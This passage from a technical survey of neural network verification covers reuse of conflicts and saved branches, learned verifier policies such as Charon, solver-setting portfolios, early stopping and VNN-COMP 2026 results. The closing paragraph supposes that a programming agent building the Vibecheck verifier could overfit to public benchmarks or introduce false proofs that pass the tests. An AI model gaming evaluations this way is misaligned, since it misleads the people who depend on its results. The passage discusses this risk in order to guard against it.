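In a search for the largest robust radius, conflicts therefore carry over only from larger radii to smaller ones. Suppose a binary search finds a counterexample at 0.05, proves robustness at 0.025 and then tries 0.0375. The verifier can reuse the conflicts from branches it closed at 0.05 before finding the counterexample, but not the conflicts from 0.025. Those make up a complete proof, but the box at 0.0375 contains inputs that the proof did not cover. Trying the radii in decreasing order would make every earlier conflict reusable, but it would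 usually take many more queries than a binary search.

The verifier gives the conflicts to a SAT solver, which checks them against each new subproblem. Suppose a conflict rules out neuron A being active, B inactive and C active at the same time. If a subproblem has all three, the verifier can close it immediately. If A is active and B is inactive, C must be inactive, so the verifier doesn't have to split on C.

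Elsaleh and colleagues tested this on 1,000 MNIST images, searching for each image's robust radius to within 0.001. Reuse lowered the average time per image from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds and raised the number of radii found within the time limit from 160 to 185. The verifier recorded an average of 107 conflicts per image, but these conflicts closed a subproblem or fixed a unit only about eight times. Even a few uses can save a lot of time if they come near the top of the search tree.

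Reuse helped more when the verifier responded to timeouts by dividing the input region. Each query starts with a five-second limit. If it times out, the verifier halves the widest input range and tries each half with a limit of 7.5 seconds, and so on. Each half is a narrower query, so the verifier can reuse every conflict from the unfinished run. Without reuse, the work done before each timeout is lost. On 491 queries about a spacecraft docking system, reuse reduced the average time from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds.

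### Saved branches in verified explanations

A verified explanation also requires a long series of similar queries, but the set of allowed inputs often grows from one query to the next instead of shrinking. Each time the verifier shows that a pixel is unnecessary, later queries let that pixel vary too, so conflicts from earlier queries may no longer be valid.

De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban therefore reuse only the splits, in a simplified version of IVAN's approach. At the end of each query, their verifier saves the final regions of the tree, including any it has not yet closed. For the next query, it starts from those regions, computes new bounds for them and splits them further if necessary.

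On networks with 100 ReLUs, saving branches cut the average time per explanation from 477 to 275 seconds for traffic signs and from 198 to 111 seconds for CIFAR-10. On two larger networks, with about 25,000 and 230,000 ReLUs, it changed the time by less than 2%. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban explain that with so many ReLUs, a split that helps one query is less likely to help the next.

Saved branches can also slow a query down. If the saved tree has L final regions, the verifier has to compute at least L bounds, even if the new property is easy to prove. A fresh search that ends with M final regions needs 2M − 1. Reuse can therefore reduce the number of computations only if

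L < 2M − 1.

For example, reusing 1,000 saved regions takes at least 1,000 computations, whereas a fresh search that needs only 300 regions finishes after 599 computations. The problem can get worse over a series of queries, because each query inherits all the earlier splits and may add more.

To limit this, the verifier discards a saved tree that has too many regions. On the network with about 25,000 ReLUs, a limit of 25 regions cut the average time per MNIST explanation from 786 seconds to 613. When it tests pixels one at a time, the verifier also discards the tree after a timeout, since reusing it would probably cause another timeout.

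De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban saved much more time by reusing failed searches for counterexamples. Each failed search ends at an input that comes close to changing the classification. The next search starts from that input and changes only the newly added pixels, which leaves far fewer possibilities to try. This is always safe, because the verifier checks any counterexample by running the network. On the networks with 100 ReLUs, reusing failed searches reduced the average time from 275 to 55 seconds for traffic signs and from 111 to 25 seconds for CIFAR-10, on top of the saving from reused branches.

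Elsaleh and colleagues also tested conflict reuse on explanations, using a method that tries to free groups of pixels. When a group fails, the method tries a smaller one, which narrows the query, so the verifier can keep its conflicts. But only 70 of 1,000 traffic-sign images produced any conflicts that later queries could use. On those 70, reuse reduced the average explanation size only from 848.5 to 844.2 input features. During the first 20 seconds or so, the version with reuse was sometimes slightly behind because it spent time recording conflicts it could not yet use.

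## Can a verifier be tuned or trained to reach verdicts sooner?

Developers usually choose settings, such as how many levels of lookahead to use or when to discard a saved tree, by trying a few values. A program can also search for good values by running the verifier on a set of training problems, measuring the total time to a verdict, changing the settings and trying again.

### Charon

Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization and Abstraction*, used this approach to train a verifier called Charon, which splits input ranges. For each region, Charon takes these steps:

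1. Search by gradient descent for the input where the correct class has the smallest lead over the others. If the lead is zero or negative, return that input as a counterexample.
2. Otherwise, use a learned policy to choose an analysis, and run it.
3. If the analysis proves the property, close the region.
4. If not, use a second learned policy to choose where to cut the region, and repeat on both parts.

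(To guarantee that the search ends, Charon also accepts inputs where the lead is barely above zero, so a "violated" answer may be a near miss.)

The first policy chooses between intervals and zonotopes, and decides how many of them the analysis may use at once. Using two zonotopes lets the analysis cover the active and inactive cases of an unstable unit separately, which is more precise than covering both with one but takes longer. The second policy cuts either the longest input range or the range of the input that most influences the correct class's score. It places the cut at the centre of the region, at the input found in step 1, or somewhere in between.

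Anderson and colleagues illustrate this with a network that computes the exclusive-or of two inputs, each between 0.3 and 0.7. A zonotope fails on the whole region, so Charon cuts the first input at 0.5. A zonotope proves the left half but fails on the right half, so Charon cuts the second input there at 0.42. Intervals are enough to prove the lower part, and a zonotope proves the upper part. The proof takes five analyses, one of them with intervals, which take less computation.

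Both policies use the same four numbers: the smallest lead found, the steepness of the network at that input, the input's distance from the centre of the region, and the region's average width. Weighted sums of these numbers determine five choices, so training has to find only about 20 weights.

The training objective is the total time over the training problems, where a problem that Charon fails to solve within t seconds counts as p × t. Anderson and colleagues set t to 700 and p to 2, so each failure costs 1,400 seconds, as in PAR-2. The penalty determines how much speed the policy gives up for precision. Suppose one policy solves 10 of 12 problems in 20 seconds each, and another solves 11 in 150 seconds each:

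| Penalty factor p | Cost of the fast policy | Cost of the precise policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,600 s | 2,350 s |
| 2 | 3,000 s | 3,050 s |
| 10 | 14,200 s | 8,650 s |

With p = 2, training would just prefer the fast policy, and with p = 10 it would clearly prefer the precise one.

Gradient descent cannot minimise this objective, because a tiny change in a weight can make the verifier choose a different analysis and abruptly change the running time. Each trial can also take up to 2.3 hours of processor time for its 12 problems. Charon's training therefore uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the trials so far. It then tries weights for which the model predicts good results or is still very uncertain.

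The 12 training problems came from an aircraft network, but the tests used 602 problems on seven image networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds of processor time. Charon solved about 60% more problems than the more precise version of AI², an earlier incomplete verifier, and about 85% more than the faster version. On the 585 problems without convolutional layers, it solved 2.6 times as many as ReluVal, a complete verifier with hand-written rules, and 16.6 times as many as Reluplex.

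Much of that lead came from finding counterexamples. Charon found 123, Reluplex one and ReluVal none. On the properties that hold, ReluVal still solved only 35% to 70% as many as Charon. But the two tools also compute bounds differently, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of training. A better test would replace Charon's trained policy with a fixed, hand-written one and change nothing else.

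### Automatic configuration

Verifiers that call a general-purpose solver also depend on the solver's settings. Gurobi has at least 62 that affect its speed, and verifiers have usually left them at their defaults. Researchers tuned these settings in two verifiers, Venus and MIPVerify (from Tjeng and colleagues), using SMAC, a program that searches for good settings by Bayesian optimisation. They aimed to minimise average processor time under PAR-10.

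No single configuration was much better than the default on average. One was 500 times faster on one instance but timed out on another that the default could solve. The researchers therefore built a portfolio of up to four configurations, which run in parallel until one reaches a verdict. The tuning program credits a new configuration only for instances where it beats those already in the portfolio, so a configuration that is useless on most instances can still be added.

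The portfolios were tested on two MNIST networks, one of which had been trained for robustness and was much harder to verify. The times are PAR-10 averages over instances that at least one method solved.

| Verifier and network | Default | Portfolio | Default timeouts | Portfolio timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify, harder network | 20,117 s | 8,478 s | 17.7% | 15.0% |
| MIPVerify, easier network | 2,969 s | 1,844 s | 1.6% | 1.4% |
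| Venus, harder network | 6,534 s | 636 s | 9.8% | 6.1% |
| Venus, easier network | 1,975 s | 272 s | 1.6% | 0.6% |

In the first row, the portfolio is 2.4 times faster than the default on one core. The headline speedup for this case, 4.7, is relative to the default on 32 cores, which uses far more processor time.

The penalty for timeouts also inflates these ratios. MIPVerify's limit was 38,400 seconds, but each timeout enters the average as ten times that, or 384,000 seconds. If each timeout counted only as the limit, then judging by the number of timeouts, the portfolio would be about 1.2 times faster than the one-core default in the first row and about three times faster in the third. Most of the gain for MIPVerify therefore comes from extra verdicts rather than faster ones.

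Tuning also needs training instances that the verifier can solve. On the aircraft networks, MIPVerify timed out on more than 80% of instances with its default settings. The other configurations timed out on those instances too, so SMAC could not distinguish good settings from bad ones, and the researchers tuned only Venus on these networks.

### Portfolios of different verifiers

A portfolio can also combine separate tools. In *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in CPU-based Local Robustness Verification*, König, Bosman and colleagues compared five verifiers on 79 image networks, with 100 robustness properties per network. Each run had one processor core and a one-hour limit. All five tools could handle the 50 networks with only ReLU units and no pooling layers, which gave 2,500 instances for MNIST and 2,500 for CIFAR-10.

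To measure what each tool adds to a portfolio, they computed its Shapley value, an idea from game theory. This is the number of instances that the tool solves and the tools added before it do not, averaged over every possible order of adding the tools. In a portfolio of two tools that solve the same 100 instances and no others, each has a value of 50.

| Verifier | MNIST: solved | MNIST: Shapley value | CIFAR-10: solved | CIFAR-10: Shapley value |
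|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriNet | 1,799 | 618 | 841 | 330 |
| nnenum | 1,754 | 600 | 76 | 28 |
| Marabou | 1,001 | 312 | 400 | 117 |
| Neurify | 871 | 265 | 915 | 411 |
| BaBSB | 358 | 118 | 307 | 86 |

No tool was best everywhere. The rank of nnenum changed most clearly, from a close second on MNIST to last on CIFAR-10. This may be partly because the MNIST instances mostly test whether a tool can prove that a property holds, while the CIFAR-10 instances mostly test whether it can find a violation. König reports that, of the instances solved by at least one tool, 1,744 of 1,913 on MNIST were "holds" verdicts and 946 of 972 on CIFAR-10 were violations.

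BaBSB solved the fewest MNIST instances, but König and colleagues found that removing it from the portfolio would lose more verdicts than removing VeriNet, because other tools solve most of the instances that VeriNet does.

Running two tools for half an hour each adds fewer verdicts than these differences suggest. On MNIST, VeriNet and nnenum together would have solved 1,817 instances, only 18 more than VeriNet alone with the full hour. A program that always picked the right tool could have solved all 1,913, but a real one would have to predict the right tool from features of the instance. Training it takes a lot of data, and it will sometimes pick the wrong tool.

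The type of network can matter even more than the data set. Some networks use tanh units, which apply a smooth curve in place of ReLU. On 600 MNIST instances from these networks, VeriNet solved 556, while the GPU-based verifiers in König's later tests together solved 319. On the 600 CIFAR-10 instances with tanh units, VeriNet solved none and the GPU-based verifiers solved 497.

### Learned splitting rules

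Training can also improve the choice of splits. Strong branching usually chooses well but is too slow for large networks, so in 2019 researchers trained a graph neural network to imitate it. The graph it takes as input consists of the units of the network being verified and the weights connecting them. A single pass scores every unstable unit, which replaces thousands of bound computations.

The trained rule roughly halved the number of subproblems and the running time compared with the best hand-designed rule at the time. But by 2021 a hand-designed rule, FSB, had overtaken a trained one.

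A rule trained by imitation has the same limits as strong branching, which looks only one split ahead. Reinforcement learning can instead reward a rule for finishing the whole search sooner, for example by giving it −1 for every subproblem. In the earlier network with two hidden units, starting with the second unit would score −3, and starting with the first would score −7. *Learning to Split* uses reinforcement learning for series of queries about the same network, where a rule can learn from earlier searches which splits worked.

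Long searches are harder to learn from because a poor total score after 50,000 subproblems is not enough to identify which early split was the mistake. If the run times out, the total score is also unknown.

The rule also takes time to run. One of De Palma and colleagues' verifiers spent about 6 milliseconds on each subproblem. A trained rule that added another 6 milliseconds would have to halve the number of subproblems to keep the total running time the same.

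### Stopping runs that will time out

Another way to save time is to predict which runs will time out and stop them early. Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025), in *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, trained a program to do this for three verifiers, each limited to 600 seconds per instance. Every 10 seconds, the program estimates whether the verifier will reach a verdict in the time left. If the estimated probability of a timeout is at least 99%, it stops the run and returns "unknown".

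Some of the information it uses is fixed from the start, such as the initial bounds on the output, the number of unstable units and how close an attack came to a counterexample. The rest changes during the run, including the current bounds, the depth of the search tree and the share of branches already closed. Kaulen and colleagues trained a separate random forest for each checkpoint, which combines the predictions of 200 decision trees.

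They ran every instance to the end once, then used the logs to work out what early stopping would have done. The table shows some of the results for α,β-CROWN.

| Benchmark | Instances | Time without early stopping | Time with early stopping | Verdicts without it | Verdicts lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 layers of 100 | 960 | 31.4 h | 22.0 h | 868 | 0 |
| MNIST, 8 layers of 100 | 947 | 41.3 h | 17.9 h | 767 | 1 |
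| MNIST, small convolutional | 980 | 1.3 h | 1.0 h | 979 | 10 |
| Marabou (CIFAR-10) | 500 | 51.7 h | 2.5 h | 193 | 1 |
| Oval21 (CIFAR-10) | 500 | 50.5 h | 7.6 h | 210 | 3 |
| Vision transformer (CIFAR-10) | 500 | 41.9 h | 1.9 h | 251 | 0 |

Averaged over all benchmarks and verifiers, early stopping saved 64% of the running time. It lost 41 of 13,348 verdicts, or 0.3%.

Ten of those 41 came from the small convolutional network, where early stopping saved only about 16 minutes. Only one of the network's 980 instances had timed out, so the program had almost no examples of failure to learn from. Early stopping is not worth using on such a benchmark, because it can save hardly any time.

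On some of the other benchmarks, a shorter time limit might have worked nearly as well. In the Marabou benchmark, the 307 timeouts took 51.2 of the 51.7 hours. A limit of 20 seconds per instance would have cut the total to at most 2.3 hours, slightly less than early stopping needed. It would probably have lost few verdicts, since α,β-CROWN solved most of the solvable instances there before the first check. But on the MNIST network with eight layers, solved instances took an average of 53 seconds, so a 20-second limit would have lost far more verdicts. The trained program adapts to such differences, whereas a user would have to guess the right limit for each benchmark.

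### When does tuning pay for itself?

If tuning takes C seconds and then saves s seconds per instance, it makes up for the time it took after C/s instances. Tuning each Gurobi portfolio took 192 hours, or 691,200 seconds, plus some time for validation. For MIPVerify on the harder MNIST network, tuning saved roughly 800 seconds of processor time per solvable instance, with timeouts counted at the limit. At that rate, it made up for the 192 hours after about 860 such instances, less than a tenth of the size of the MNIST test set.

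The same calculation gives a very different result for Venus on the aircraft networks. The PAR-10 average fell from 1,314 to 443 seconds, but most of that difference came from a single instance that the default failed to solve. With timeouts counted at the limit of 14,400 seconds, tuning saved only about 120 seconds per instance. At that rate, it would take nearly 6,000 instances to save as much time as the tuning took, and this benchmark had 172. Tuning could still be worthwhile for a developer who repeatedly retrains and re-verifies the networks, provided the tuned settings continue to work.

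Early stopping also takes time to set up, because the program learns from full-length runs. In each test on Oval21, it learned from 400 instances, which took α,β-CROWN about 40 hours. It then saved about 309 seconds per new instance, so it would take about 470 new instances to recover those 40 hours.

That figure assumes the training runs have no other use. Someone with 1,000 similar instances to verify could run the first 400 in full, keep their verdicts, and use early stopping on the other 600. The total would be about 50 hours instead of 101, a saving of about half rather than the 85% in the original results, which leave out the training runs.

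Some tuning must be repeated for every instance. König, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks*, used SMAC to improve the straight lines that bound smooth, S-shaped units. A line can touch such a curve at many points, and the best point depends on the rest of the network. SMAC searches for the two numbers, shared by all units, that give the highest lower bound on the network's output. One is a starting point, and the other is a factor that moves the point until the line is valid.

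This tuning improved the bound by 25% on average and proved some properties that the standard lines could not. But SMAC has to recompute the network's bounds for every pair it tries, and this work does not carry over to later instances. SMAC also optimizes the bound rather than the time to a verdict, so the tuned method may take longer on instances that the standard lines already prove.

### New networks and familiar benchmarks

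A policy that works on its training problems may fail on a different network. Charon provides the best evidence against this worry, since it was trained on a network with five inputs and tested on image networks with hundreds or thousands. Anderson and colleagues suspect that using few features kept the policy from overfitting to accidental details of the training problems.

The evidence for early stopping is narrower because Kaulen and colleagues trained and tested a separate program for each benchmark and verifier, using training and test instances from the same source. We therefore can't tell from their results how many verdicts such a program would lose on an unfamiliar network. A user could estimate this loss by running a small random sample of the stopped instances to the full time limit.

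Competition results may also reflect tuning by hand, because developers see the benchmarks in advance and choose their tool's settings. König notes that ordinary users, by contrast, often run a tool with its default settings and may not know how to improve them. Fifteen of the 24 benchmarks in the main track of VNN-COMP 2026 have a year between 2022 and 2024 in their names, so developers have had plenty of time to adapt their tools to them.

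Several tools adapt to individual benchmarks. The NNV team describes tailoring its approach "depending on the benchmark at hand". The α,β-CROWN team publishes a separate competition version and asks people to use the main version for anything except reproducing the results. Kaulen and colleagues excluded the verifier MN-BaB from their tests because its public code was unmaintained and had only a few usable configurations, each made for a specific benchmark.

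Tuning a verifier for a benchmark is legitimate, and an engineer with one important network would want to do the same. But it makes the competition's ranking a poor guide for someone who plans to run a tool with its default settings, because the competition does not measure how tools perform on new networks with those settings.

NeuralSAT's developers say that their tool needs no tuning and ran on the wide range of competition benchmarks without any. In 2026 it settled about five sixths as many instances as α,β-CROWN, which suggests that a tool can settle a large majority of the benchmark instances without special settings for each one. The two tools also use different methods, so the gap between them does not measure the value of tuning.

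SuperSimple takes the opposite approach to the same problem. In describing it, Kaulen cites earlier work on the growing computing demands of complete verification and the difficulty of configuring the leading tools. He offers SuperSimple as an indication of what people can achieve without expert knowledge or large computers.

### Vibecheck

Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, took automation further, since an AI system wrote the verifier. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using Opus 4.8. Ladner and colleagues report that it combines many of the field's known techniques, including zonotopes, adjustable slopes and mixed-integer programming, with a GPU-based branch and bound solver that its developers call "maybe new".

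Vibecheck gave no wrong answers and settled nearly as many instances as α,β-CROWN, which builds on years of published research. Nnenum, an older verifier entered by a team that also included Wehbe and Bak, came eleventh. These results show that two people with a programming agent can now build a leading verifier quickly. It is less clear how much the agent contributed, because Bak had years of experience with verifiers.

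A programming agent can improve a verifier much as Bayesian optimisation improved Charon, by making a change, measuring the result and deciding what to try next. But the agent can rewrite any part of the program, while Charon's training could adjust only about 20 weights. The competition is convenient for this process because its benchmarks are public before the tools are due, and the organisers have released their evaluation platform so that teams can run the same tests on their own servers.

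This freedom increases the risk of overfitting. An agent that sees only times and verdicts could add special cases that help only on the public benchmarks. It could also introduce an error that speeds up the verifier by producing false proofs, and the tests would not reveal it unless some instances had known counterexamples. Vibecheck's clean record, including its first place on SoundnessBench, is reassuring about such errors. Testing for overfitting would require networks that the developers and their agent had not seen before they finished the code.
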